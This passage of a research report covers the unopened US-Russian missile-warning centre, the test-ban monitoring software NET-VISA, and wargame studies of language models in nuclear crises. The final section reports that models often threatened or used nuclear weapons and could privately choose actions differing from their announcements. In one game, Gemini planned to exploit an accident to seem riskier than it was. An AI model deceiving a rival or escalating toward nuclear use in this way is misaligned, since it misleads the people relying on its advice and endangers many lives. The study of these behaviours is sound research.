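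Freeman and McFarland discuss an idea from the risk researcher Christian Ruhl that suits the Chinese system better. A text-only link could let an official acknowledge a message without sending a formal reply, so a junior officer could show that it had arrived without committing the leadership to anything. Software could acknowledge it even faster, but the sender would learn only that a machine had received it. In a crisis, the American side would want to know that a person with authority had read the message.

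China's defence minister did not take the call in 2023, and no software could have made him take it. A government could in principle let an AI system answer calls on its behalf, but the answer would reassure a rival only if the country's leaders backed it, and they would first have to decide to respond.

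## The shared warning centre that was signed and never opened

A government chooses what to tell a rival through hotlines and launch notices. In September 1998 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to go further and share what their countries' warning sensors detected. The only sharing that took place was one-way, with Russian officers in Colorado watching American data for about two weeks around New Year 2000. In June 2000 the two countries signed a memorandum to open a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) in Moscow, but they never built it.

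### Two weeks in Colorado Springs

The temporary centre was a response to the "Y2K bug". Many older computers stored years as two digits, and engineers feared they would read 2000 as 1900. American officials thought Russia's warning satellites might send false data or shut down, though they did not expect missiles to launch themselves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*. If the satellites failed, Russian officers in Colorado could tell Moscow what American sensors were detecting. In the Department of Defense's *US-Russia Shared Early Warning Agreement* (2000), a senior official recalled that the Pentagon was already planning a room there to train Americans for the Moscow centre when someone suggested using it for the changeover.

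The plan nearly collapsed in the spring of 1999, when Russia broke off talks in protest at NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. It was revived late that summer after American prodding, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions*. The two defence ministers signed an agreement on 13 September, and the centre began operating around the clock on 30 December.

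Three American officers, three Russian officers and two American translators worked each shift, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000). NORAD sent them processed data instead of raw readings. For any launch, they would learn the time, starting point and direction, the time and place of impact, the type of missile, and whether there was one missile or several. The United States had wanted both countries to contribute data, but Russia refused because its officials did not want to reveal their system's strengths and weaknesses. The Russian officers could therefore pass on information only by telephone.

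On 31 December 1999 American satellites detected three short-range Scud missiles that Russian troops had fired into Chechnya. Nextgov's *Koskinen says U.S. all clear for now; Russian scud a Y2K dud* (1999) reports that the Scuds flew less than 500 kilometres, the minimum range the centre was supposed to monitor, and that American officials said the launches were unrelated to computer faults. The sensors picked up no unexpected launches during the changeover to 2000, and the biggest surprise for the officers that night was Yeltsin's resignation.

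The Pentagon's one significant computer failure affected a reconnaissance satellite system, leaving a ground station unable to process incoming data for several hours. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, explained in *DoD News Briefing* (2000) that engineers had tested the system in segments because it was always in use and had no spare. Each segment passed, but the system failed when they put the segments together. Engineers linking two countries' warning systems would face the same difficulty, because neither country could switch its system off for a full test.

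Jon Wolfsthal of the Carnegie Endowment later called the Colorado centre "incredibly useful" and said it had built trust between the two countries' warning staff, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes*. The centre showed that they could work together, but nobody there had to decide whether to believe American data that contradicted Russian data. The Jamestown Foundation noted that Russia had also backed away from an earlier proposal to host American officers in Moscow.

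### Which launches the Moscow centre would report

Clinton and Russia's new president, Vladimir Putin, signed the memorandum on 4 June 2000. It would have created the first permanent joint operation involving American and Russian military personnel, according to the White House's *Agreement on the Establishment of a Joint Warning Center* (2000). The memorandum, published in full as the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), took effect immediately and was to last ten years. The centre was to start work after a year. Testing would take up to 100 days, and the data exchange would then begin in three phases.

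| Phase | Launches that each side would report when its sensors detected them |
|---|---|
| I | Either country's intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, and its space launches "with rare exceptions" |
| II | Also either country's other ballistic missiles that fly farther than 1,500 km or higher than 500 km |
| III | Also other countries' ballistic missiles that fly farther or higher than 500 km and whose path crosses or ends in American or Russian territory, and space launches heading over either country |

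Each side would report the other's launches as well as its own, so both could check whether their sensor data matched. Either side could also choose to report other objects, such as satellites falling out of orbit. Pentagon officials expected each phase to last about three months.

The rules for reporting other countries' launches left much to each side's judgement. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Early Warning System Agreement*, an official confirmed that the United States would not have to report an Israeli launch that was not heading for Russia. But each side would have to report any foreign launch it believed could confuse the other's warning system.

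A reporter asked how this would have worked in 1995, when the West thought the Norwegian research rocket was harmless and Russia did not. The official replied that launches close to Russia would generally qualify. The memorandum's definitions were firmer. They covered unarmed rockets and counted a rocket as American if an American organisation owned it, wherever it was launched. A NASA rocket that climbed above 500 kilometres would therefore have fallen under the second phase, whether or not anyone in Washington thought it threatening.

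### What the reports would leave out

According to the White House briefing, reports would arrive in "a minute or less", but the memorandum called only for near real time "if possible". They would contain the same facts as in Colorado, when available, and the Pentagon planned to send only unclassified information. The format gave times to the minute and directions in whole degrees. At a distance of 8,000 kilometres, rounding to a whole degree could shift a missile's estimated path by about 50 kilometres. This is accurate enough to distinguish a missile heading for Moscow from one heading for the Pacific, but does not reveal how precise the sensors are.

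Some omissions would have made the reports less useful in an emergency. Neither side would say which sensors its data came from, so Russian officers would not know whether satellites and radar had both detected a launch. The format also recorded launches only as single or multiple. In 1983 Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm partly because it showed only five missiles, and he could not have known from a report of a "multiple" launch whether the Americans saw five or 200.

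The format had no entry for "nothing detected". There were no missiles to report in the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, so the rival's display would have stayed blank. Officers would have had to ask their foreign colleagues whether a blank display meant no launch, a broken link or a decision to withhold data.

### Who would sit in the room

The centre was to occupy an old school in Moscow, with a staff of 16 Americans and 81 Russians. Most of the Russians would be guards, cooks, cleaners and electricians. Two officers from each country would be on duty at all times, under two heads with equal authority. Most of the officers would be lieutenants and captains, but they would have secure lines to senior commanders at home.

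American and Russian data would appear on separate screens. The Pentagon official said the planners had decided early on not to combine the data on one display. Officers would compare the screens by eye, and cameras could send pictures of both to each country's own warning centre.

Reporters asked why the two governments needed a building when they could send each other the data. The White House official answered that officers who knew each other could discuss a puzzling signal face to face, alert their commanders and resolve it "within minutes". The memorandum left the procedures for this to a Joint Commission of more senior officials, who would also oversee the centre.

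The commission would normally meet twice a year and decide by agreement. If its members could not agree within 30 days, the question would go to the two governments. The memorandum provided for no outside arbiter. This process might work for disputes about staffing or equipment, but during an alarm the two sides would have to rely on the four officers on duty and the people they could reach by telephone.

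### Why it never opened

The negotiators settled what language the centre's signs would be in, but left taxes and legal liability for later. They also agreed that construction could not begin until a liability agreement was in force, so either government could easily delay the centre without rejecting it.

In 2001 Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, said Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on imported equipment and accept liability for the construction, Fox News reported. American officials feared that agreeing would set a precedent for other projects. Jamison thought the centre could open for testing by the end of 2002 if diplomats settled these issues within two months. Admiral James Ellis later named cost-sharing as another obstacle, according to Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*. The memorandum split costs equally, and the Pentagon estimated that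 the site and its renovation would cost only about $7 million.

The State Department's leaked cable *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008) shows that lawyers in Moscow were still discussing liability that month. When the Russians asked what damage the Americans were worried about, the Americans suggested a drunken visitor smashing computers, a car accident, or a design fault that made a terrorist attack on the building more harmful to its neighbours. By the end of the day, the Russian lawyers had provisionally accepted that the two governments would not sue each other. They would not extend this protection to American contractors, and wanted them to buy insurance and answer to Russian courts. The head of the Russian delegation said he could not justify corporate immunity to his parliament.

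Other accounts give political reasons. In April 2007 two unnamed Russian officials said that whether the centre opened depended on an American plan to put ten missile interceptors in Poland, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*. Russia would not want to reveal details of its warning system to a country building defences against its missiles. American officials were surprised, and one said he knew only of "relatively minor" problems. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general who had worked on nuclear strategy, blamed the failure on both sides' lack of political will. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, by contrast, attributes it to liability and taxes alone.

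The legal problems were probably real but solvable, and neither government wanted the centre enough to make the concessions they required. These problems had stopped the project by 2001, so the later dispute over Poland cannot explain the early delays. But in 2006 the two governments settled similar liability questions for a more contentious plutonium disposal project, and in 2008 their lawyers narrowed the remaining dispute over the centre in a day. A presidential order might have settled the matter in 2001, when relations were better, but by 2007 Russia had a strategic reason to let the talks drag on.

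### Would Moscow have believed American data?

Geoffrey Forden, an MIT researcher, argued in 2001 that the centre would fail even if it opened. He told a seminar that Moscow would not rely on information from the United States when tensions were high. The Cato Institute used the same objection to argue for helping Russia repair its own satellites.

Supporters replied that the two systems worked better together. Bruce Blair, who had worked with Russian scientists on simulations of missile launches between the Middle East and Europe, said the combined systems performed 20 to 70 percent better than either alone. American satellites covered more of the Earth, while Russian radars were closer to the Middle East. Supporters also pointed to the personal trust that officers had built in Colorado.

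This reply is convincing for missiles from other countries, since neither the United States nor Russia would usually have a reason to lie about them. It does not answer Forden's objection, which concerns an American attack on Russia. A blank American screen would be no more convincing than a denial by telephone, because the United States would also keep it blank during a real attack. Personal trust would help little, because American lieutenants in Moscow would not know about a surprise attack and could honestly deny one that was under way.

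Years of accurate reports would show Russia that American sensors worked well and American officers were competent, so it could take a report of an unfamiliar rocket more seriously. They would be much weaker evidence against deception, because a government planning a surprise attack would have every reason to report honestly until the day it struck.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. The National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021), by committees of Russian and American experts, explains that raw satellite data could reveal how sensitive a sensor is and how its software works. A government would therefore probably filter the data before sharing it, which would cause some delay and could raise doubts about whether the data were genuine. Filtering out signs of a sensor's weaknesses can also remove evidence of a launch. Raw data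 would be harder to fake, but a rival could use it to learn what the sensors miss.

Data from a neutral source would be more credible. The Cato Institute suggested that American and Russian sensors could supply data to joint centres for China, India and Pakistan, to help stop a nuclear accident from becoming a regional war. This would work only if all three governments believed that the United States and Russia favoured none of them.

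### Later plans for shared warning

In June 2000 General Vladimir Yakovlev, commander of Russia's strategic missile forces, said all nuclear-armed states should join the process if the Moscow centre worked, the Nautilus Institute reported. Later plans mostly involved Russia, the United States and NATO, and concerned missile defence more than false alarms.

During the dispute over missile defences in Europe, the United States offered Russia near-real-time warning data at joint centres in Moscow, near Brussels or both, according to a chronology from the National Academies Press. At their Chicago summit in May 2012, NATO leaders said they looked forward to a joint centre with Russia that would combine missile data, something the planners of the Moscow centre had chosen not to attempt. The NATO-Russian centre never opened either, and NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia in 2014, after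 Russia annexed Crimea.

Under a 2012 plan from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the parties had to share an assessment of the threat and believe it was real before they could cooperate on missile defence. NATO and Russia did not meet this condition, because the United States said its defences were aimed at Iranian missiles and Russia denied that Iran was a threat. Washington considered sharing some classified data, but an American official said it was making "no progress" in overcoming Russian opposition to the defences, according to The Moscow Times' *Secret Data Offered for Missile Shield Approval*.

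The 2021 report, written by American and Russian committees, accepted that politics had so far ruled out cooperation but still proposed a new centre modelled on the JDEC. The Russian committee calculated that, with shared data, Russia would need 12 interceptors instead of 22 to 24 for a 95 percent chance of stopping five warheads. Although the committees were trying to cooperate, the American one could not check this figure and had to take it on trust, because the Russians would not show it the simulations they had used.

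The committees also recommended that the two countries compare their sensors' readings of the same harmless things, such as mountain ranges, lightning and sunlight reflected off water or ice. The two countries had tried something similar with the Russian-American Observation Satellites, a pair that would have viewed the same scenes from different angles. They cancelled the project in 2004, reportedly because they could not agree on terms.

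### What a centre that used AI could expect

An AI centre would face the same legal problems and add new ones. Under the memorandum, the two sides had to agree on how to certify all software, and neither could share the other's software without permission. Each country's export laws also applied to any transfer of technology. These rules would be manageable for a simple display program that rarely changed, but developers update AI models often, and each update could require a new certificate. Lawyers could not settle who would pay for an accident in the car park, and for an AI centre they would also have to decide who was responsible if a model misread a launch.

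Another obstacle would be that governments withhold the data a model needs to classify missiles, such as how the brightness of a plume changes over time. With reports as short as the JDEC's, a model could do little more than match the two sides' detections with each other and with launch notices, which hardly needs AI.

AI also would not make a rival's data more believable. If the United States removed a launch from its data before sending it, a shared model would report that there had been no launch. If each country ran its own model and sent only the result, the other would have even less to check than it would have had at the JDEC. A joint model could still catch honest mistakes if both sides supplied real data.

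The sensor comparisons from the 2021 report look more promising. Each country could use recordings of sunlight, lightning and known test rockets to train its own model, without giving the other access to live warning data. Both could observe the same events, so either could spot a doctored recording by comparing it with its own. The recordings would address the kind of error that caused the Soviet alarm of 1983. But they would reveal something about each country's sensors, so governments might have to blur them before sharing them, making them less useful for training.

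The JDEC's failure is weak evidence about whether shared data, with or without AI, would work in a crisis, because no officer ever used the centre. But its history suggests that rivals may well abandon an AI centre when relations worsen and they need it most. Disputes over Yugoslavia led Russia to walk out of the talks, and disputes over Crimea led NATO to suspend cooperation. Russia and the United States have apparently kept notifying each other of launches through worse crises, but these notices reveal little and don't require foreign officers in the capital.

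The Colorado centre opened less than four months after the ministers signed the agreement. It had a deadline that nobody could postpone, the host country supplied all the electronic data, and it was to close after a few weeks. A government could offer an AI demonstration on similar terms by inviting a rival's officers to watch its software classify real launches for a few weeks. The officers could compare the results with their own sensor data, and neither side would have to connect its warning system to the other's.

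## Automated detection already run for a treaty: the nuclear test ban

Rival states already share one automated detection system, although it looks for nuclear explosions instead of missiles. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, and its 187 signatories include the United States, Russia and China. Monitoring stations around the world send data to Vienna, where software searches for possible explosions and analysts from many countries correct its mistakes. Since 2018 the analysts have also used a machine-learning program.

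The treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, according to CTBTO (2026). China and the United States are among the nine. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) therefore exists only as a preparatory commission, which runs the monitoring system provisionally.

The full network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and 293 of the stations were certified by the end of 2025, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Most are seismic stations, which record waves in the ground. Others detect sound in the oceans or low-frequency sound in the air, or collect radioactive particles and gases.

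### One explosion, from the ground to governments

At 03:30 UTC on 3 September 2017, North Korea set off the largest of its six nuclear tests. The seismic waves took about 11 minutes to travel 7,360 kilometres to a station in Norway, according to *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017) by NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation. CTBTO (2017) reported that the software in Vienna made its first detection using data from 36 seismic stations. The software estimated a magnitude of 5.8, which further analysis raised to 6.1.

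States could see the data immediately, and the first automatic analysis followed after about an hour. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes the usual sequence:

1. Software examines each station's data separately and records the time, strength and direction of any signal that stands out.
2. Other software works out which signals came from the same event. Within an hour it produces a first list of events, using the main seismic stations and the ocean stations.
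3. The system automatically requests data from auxiliary seismic stations to improve the locations. A second list follows within four hours and a third within six.
4. Analysts review every event on the third list. They delete false events, correct locations, separate events that the software has merged, and look for any it has missed.
5. The analysts publish the confirmed events in the Reviewed Event Bulletin.
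6. Screening software removes events that are clearly natural.

CTBTO elsewhere gives two, six and twelve hours for the three lists, and four to six days for the analysts' bulletin.

The screening relies on physical differences between explosions and earthquakes. An explosion usually produces strong compression waves and weaker shear waves, while an earthquake does the reverse. Any very deep event must be natural, because nobody can drill that far. But these tests settle only a minority of cases. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in a poster on 25 years of screening, expected the software to rule out 32 percent of events as natural or otherwise harmless. Another 35 percent are too small to consider, 19 percent have insufficient data, and 14 percent are tested but not ruled out.

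Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but only radioactive material can prove that the explosion was nuclear. That material may never escape from the ground, and if it does, the wind still has to carry it to a station. Stations in Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon around 55 days after North Korea's test in February 2013, according to CTBTO's *DPRK nuclear tests*.

### The organisation reports and states judge

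On the day of the 2017 test, the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, called it an "unusual seismic event" (CTBTO, 2017). The Himalayan Times reported that the organisation later described it as consistent with a man-made explosion but did not call it nuclear. The organisation was cautious because its role under the treaty is to tell members what the stations detected, while each government decides whether somebody has broken the treaty.

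Later that month, China's earthquake administration called a much smaller tremor in North Korea a "suspected explosion". Zerbo gave its location and magnitude, and said analysts were investigating. Seismologists later judged it to be an earthquake.

The rule faced a harder political challenge in February 2026, when a senior American official accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China called the accusation groundless (Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026). Zerbo's successor, Robert Floyd, confirmed that the network had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. A station in Kazakhstan recorded the signals (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). Floyd said the system could identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that these events were far smaller. The data alone could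 not establish their cause.

NORSAR found a wave pattern that could fit an explosion, but natural earthquakes can look similar when only one good station records them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. The American official said China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the blast. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies study that found decoupling in rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller.

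The shared data therefore narrowed the dispute without settling it. Anyone could use the same figures for the event's time, approximate location and size, and no government had to rely on American measurements for these. But the organisation could not inspect the site, because the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force.

Rivals would probably be less willing to remain members of a body that ruled on violations, since the accused government would also help direct and fund it. A joint missile-warning centre could follow the same rule and report only that an object had risen from a certain place at a certain time. Governments would still have to decide within minutes whether it was an attack, whereas they argued about the events of 2020 for months.

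### How NET-VISA finds events

Grouping the signals is difficult because most of them are noise. Arora, Russell and Sudderth report in *NET-VISA* that as many as 90 percent of the detections at individual stations are false. The older grouping software missed nearly a third of the events in the relevant size range, and about half of the events it reported were not real.

Arora and his colleagues began a replacement in 2009. NET-VISA uses Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the false-alarm calculation for missile warning, to look for the set of events that best explains all the signals:

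P(events | signals) ∝ P(events) × P(signals | events)

The first factor on the right describes how plausible the events are before anyone looks at the signals. The model assumes an average of 4.6 events an hour, with a tenth as many for each one-unit increase in magnitude. It places 99.9 percent of the probability near the sites of past events and spreads the other 0.1 percent evenly over the Earth, so that it can detect an explosion in a place with no history of earthquakes.

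The second factor is how likely the stations would be to record these particular signals if the events had happened. For each station and type of wave, the model estimates the chance of detection from the event's magnitude, depth and distance. Unlike the older software, it also uses missing signals as evidence. If a nearby station that should have recorded an explosion recorded nothing, the model gives the explosion a lower probability.

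The program proposes events that could have caused the signals. It then repeatedly changes each event's location and size and reassigns signals to see whether the explanation improves. Finally, it deletes any event whose signals are easier to explain as noise. Because an event's score combines separate scores for each signal, engineers can see which stations led the program to report it, which would be hard with a large neural network.

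The earthquake history helps most when data are scarce. Only three stations recorded one event north of New Zealand, and the older software placed it about eight degrees of arc (nearly 900 kilometres) from where analysts located it. NET-VISA used the record of where earthquakes occur to place it within about two degrees. Relying on this history could make a bomb test in a quiet region harder to detect, but the effect is small when the signals are strong. In a run on data from 2013, North Korea's test that year received a score of 821.5, and its unusual location reduced this by only 12.7.

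### What the tests showed

Arora and colleagues trained NET-VISA on two and a half months of data and tested it on a separate week from March 2009. The analysts' list for that week contained 832 events. The older software found 69.7 percent of them, and NET-VISA found 88.5 percent without reporting more false events. Missed events fell by roughly 60 percent, from about 252 to 96.

The analysts' list was incomplete. A national earthquake catalogue based on many more stations listed 132 events in the continental United States. NET-VISA found 14.4 percent of them, while the analysts had found 3 percent, so some of the program's apparent false alarms must have been real events that the analysts had missed.

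The data centre in Vienna also ran its own evaluation, using the stricter Reviewed Event Bulletin as the standard. The evaluation covered three ordinary months and the aftershocks of the Tohoku earthquake in Japan.

| | Three months from 11 June 2012 | 27.5 hours from 11 March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the analysts' bulletin | 7,898 | 1,078 |
| Found by older software | 5,921 (75%) | 747 (69%) |
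| Found by NET-VISA | 6,814 (86%) | 862 (80%) |
| Older software's events with no match in the bulletin | 6,537 | 461 |
| NET-VISA's events with no match in the bulletin | 6,761 | 14 |

In the ordinary months, NET-VISA cut missed events by about 45 percent, a smaller improvement than in the developers' test but still a large one. It did not reduce the number of events with no match in the bulletin, which made up about half of what it reported. Some of these events were real but too poorly recorded to qualify. Analysts can tolerate this error rate because they check the whole list before publishing anything.

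The organisation introduced the program slowly. From January 2018, all analysts reviewed the program's additional events after finishing the older software's list. Over about the next three years, their full list of events was 4.6 percent longer than in the preceding period, an increase of about seven events a day. The gain was much smaller than the test results might suggest, because analysts had already been finding many of the events that the older software missed. In June 2023, *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, 2023) still described the program as moving towards operational use.

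CTBTO reported that in 2025 a technical working group of the member states approved NET-VISA's list as the analysts' new starting point. The approval came 16 years after the project began, even though people would still check the software's output. It is unclear whether the data centre has since switched to the new list.

*NET-VISA* works from signals that other software has already picked out, whereas the system in *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) analyses the recorded waves directly. It found many more small events and reduced the average location error by a factor of four. Arora and colleagues hoped that better monitoring would improve the treaty's prospects, because doubts about monitoring had contributed to the US Senate's rejection of it in 1999. The United States has still not ratified the treaty.

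### How states run the system before the treaty takes effect

All 187 signatories belong to the commission that directs policy, according to CTBTO (2025), and a secretariat in Vienna carries it out. The secretariat recruits from as many regions as possible. A chapter on the system by Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, has American and Russian authors who worked together at the data centre. In 2025, three years into the full-scale war in Ukraine, the organisation still held a training programme in Russia for the country's station operators.

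Signatory states receive the raw data as well as the finished lists, so a government that distrusts the Vienna software can run its own. Many have a national data centre for this purpose, and the organisation supplies equipment and training to poorer members. States also contribute software. An American data centre provided a new program for reviewing events, which 25 national centres tested and commented on. Rival states can accept an American program more easily when they can test it on data they already have.

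Only 50 of the 89 host countries have signed a formal agreement or arrangement with the commission, and 42 of these are in force. They exempt the commission from taxes and customs duties, an issue the United States and Russia never settled for their joint warning centre in Moscow. The test-ban network has grown without agreements with every host, partly because it can keep working if it loses one station for a while.

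Funding is a more persistent problem. The treaty makes member states responsible for the organisation's annual costs (*Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, on Latvia's legal database, Likumi.lv). The commission already collects contributions on a similar basis, but some states pay late. The commission's budget for 2026 and 2027 has no increase even for inflation, while many stations are reaching the end of their intended lives. The European Union said it was worried about the budget and urged states to pay their arrears, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026). Host countries must pay to run their own auxiliary seismic stations, and some developing countries have struggled to do so.

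The communications network was available 96.6 percent of the time in 2025, against a target of 99.5 percent. The downtime was equivalent to about 12 days without a connection. The organisation attributed most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance at some stations. A seismic network can usually collect the missing data later, but that would be too late for missile warning.

### How the IAEA uses remote monitoring

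The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It leaves cameras, electronic seals and radiation detectors in nuclear facilities, and some of them send encrypted data to the agency without an inspector present. Inspectors have to review huge numbers of irrelevant images, so the agency has been developing machine learning to pick out the relevant ones, such as images of someone moving a container of spent fuel. Inspectors still decide what the images mean.

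Unlike the CTBTO, the IAEA draws its own conclusions about whether states are keeping their commitments. Its Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states, can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. But the agency's monitoring covers civilian material, mostly in states without nuclear weapons, so it is a poor precedent for nuclear rivals opening their military systems to each other. The host state can also cut off the monitoring, as Iran did in 2022 when it removed 27 of the agency's cameras.

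### How far the comparison with missile warning goes

The test-ban system is too slow for missile warning. Its first automatic list appears after about an hour, by which time a missile from Russia would already have hit the United States. Faster computers would help only a little, because seismic waves take minutes to cross a continent. The human review that makes the results reliable takes days. In the three-month evaluation, NET-VISA produced more than 70 unmatched events a day, and warning officers could not investigate that many possible attacks daily.

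The organisation can also accept more false events in order to miss fewer real ones. When staff chose how much recent data NET-VISA should learn from, they treated a false event as a tenth as bad as a missed one. This makes sense when an analyst can delete the false event the next morning. In missile warning, either error could be catastrophic, and rival governments might weigh the two very differently.

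Governments designed the test-ban stations to share data. The treaty lists their locations, and their readings reveal little about anyone's military forces. Data from warning satellites and radars are much more sensitive. States that want to know more about small explosions also have their own sensors, and they choose how much of that information to reveal.

The difference in training data matters just as much. Analysts in Vienna reviewed about 945,000 events in 25 years, according to Qorbani, and NET-VISA learns from their corrections. Nearly all these events were natural, but a nuclear explosion sends out waves that the same stations can detect and the same software can group. Missile-warning software has no real attacks to learn from, so its designers could not use experience to estimate the first factor in Bayes' theorem, the probability of an attack before any sensor data is considered.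 They would have to choose that number, and rivals sharing the model would have to agree on it.

A joint record of missile launches, compiled after the event, would be a closer counterpart to the test-ban system. Participating states could supply sensors whose performance they were willing to reveal, or buy data from commercial satellites. Software would list possible launches, analysts from several countries would correct the list, and every participant would receive the data and the corrected list a few days later. Governments could use the record to check whether others had announced their launches, and to train and test their own warning software. The record would come too late to stop a false alarm, but a state would lose little if a rival withdrew during a crisis.

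## Experiments on AI models and AI-assisted people in crises

The test-ban data centre can check its software against events that analysts have confirmed, but nobody can check advice about nuclear war that way, so researchers use simulated crises and surveys. Most of the simulations test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models often recommend nuclear threats, and their advice can change when researchers ask in another language or repeat the question. Other experiments test whether people trust machines too much, and whether an automated nuclear threat works better than an ordinary one.

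These results matter for proposals that would let AI advise leaders, draft messages or launch weapons. They have little bearing on AI for monitoring, because none of the language models had to tell a missile from a sunlit cloud. Kenneth Payne of King's College London told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but he added that strategists already use such models for advice.

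### Early simulations, and what people do in the same position

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five language models by putting each in charge of eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and the researchers did not tell them that the world was simulated. All five showed some escalation, most of them even when the scenario began peacefully. In rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Some models justified attacks by citing the need to deter others or to strike first. The researchers cautioned that their instructions to the models probably affected the results.

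*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with national security experts in a simulated US-Chinese crisis. Models and experts behaved alike on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked for a team's decision directly or had the model write out the team's discussion first. In those discussions, the simulated players barely responded to each other. The models also failed to reproduce the effect of a player's background and preferences. The game offered no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether models would use nuclear weapons more readily than experts.

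People also sometimes use nuclear weapons in wargames. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, cite wargames that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer held with military officers, officials and academics. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack. A model's nuclear strike in a game is therefore weak evidence that the model is more reckless than people, unless people have played the same game. Many players who could hack the other side's system chose to do so, which also supports the red lines that Sisson and Jiang proposed against AI attacks on nuclear command.

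### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn had three steps:

1. The model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
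3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides moved at once, choosing from about 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for military targets in the disputed area. At least one side threatened a much larger strategic attack in 76 percent of the games, and three games ended in all-out nuclear war. The models never chose the eight options for making a concession. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

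The press release, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the 95 percent figure for threats instead of use. Both are correct, because both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games too. But the figure counts games, and a game lasted about 16 turns on average. According to the forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, even the most aggressive model chose tactical use or worse in at most 11 percent of its moves. If each move were independent, a player with an 11 percent chance per move would use nuclear weapons at least once in 16 moves about 84 percent of the time:

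1 − (1 − 0.11)¹⁶ ≈ 0.84

The rules also favoured escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. The victory conditions did not reward avoiding nuclear war. A model that made a concession would normally have lost territory, so the lack of concessions may reflect the scoring as much as the models.

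Accidents also pushed the games toward escalation. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of triggering an accident, which always replaced the action with one that was one to three steps more severe. According to the forum post, there were 46 accidents, and they caused two of the three all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action in both of those cases, while Gemini chose the third war deliberately.

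Only the side that had an accident knew it was one, a problem that hotlines for AI incidents are meant to address. The models sometimes tried to take advantage of these accidents. In one game, Gemini wrote that its accident had probably made it seem more willing to take risks than it was, and that it would use this impression to secure its gains. A government that relied on such a model to draft crisis messages might get advice to exploit an accident that it should explain to the other side.

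GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. In Payne's games without one, it was restrained and lost to both rivals every time. In games with a fixed final turn, it won 75 percent, and its median peak escalation level rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. A developer who tested the model only in open-ended crises would have thought it safe. Missile warning always involves a deadline, but it differs from Payne's, which was the turn on which the losing side's defeat became final. He also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

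Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. They also suggest, plausibly, that the models escalate because they learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, most of which concerns threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, while officials discuss their doubts in private, so a model that advises a president may have learned about nuclear war largely from statements intended to frighten other governments.

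### Answers that depend on the country, the run and the language

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 short scenarios with no opponent or scoring, and asked eight models to recommend one action from a fixed list. They varied which country was making the decision, and each model answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. The models recommended threats far more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

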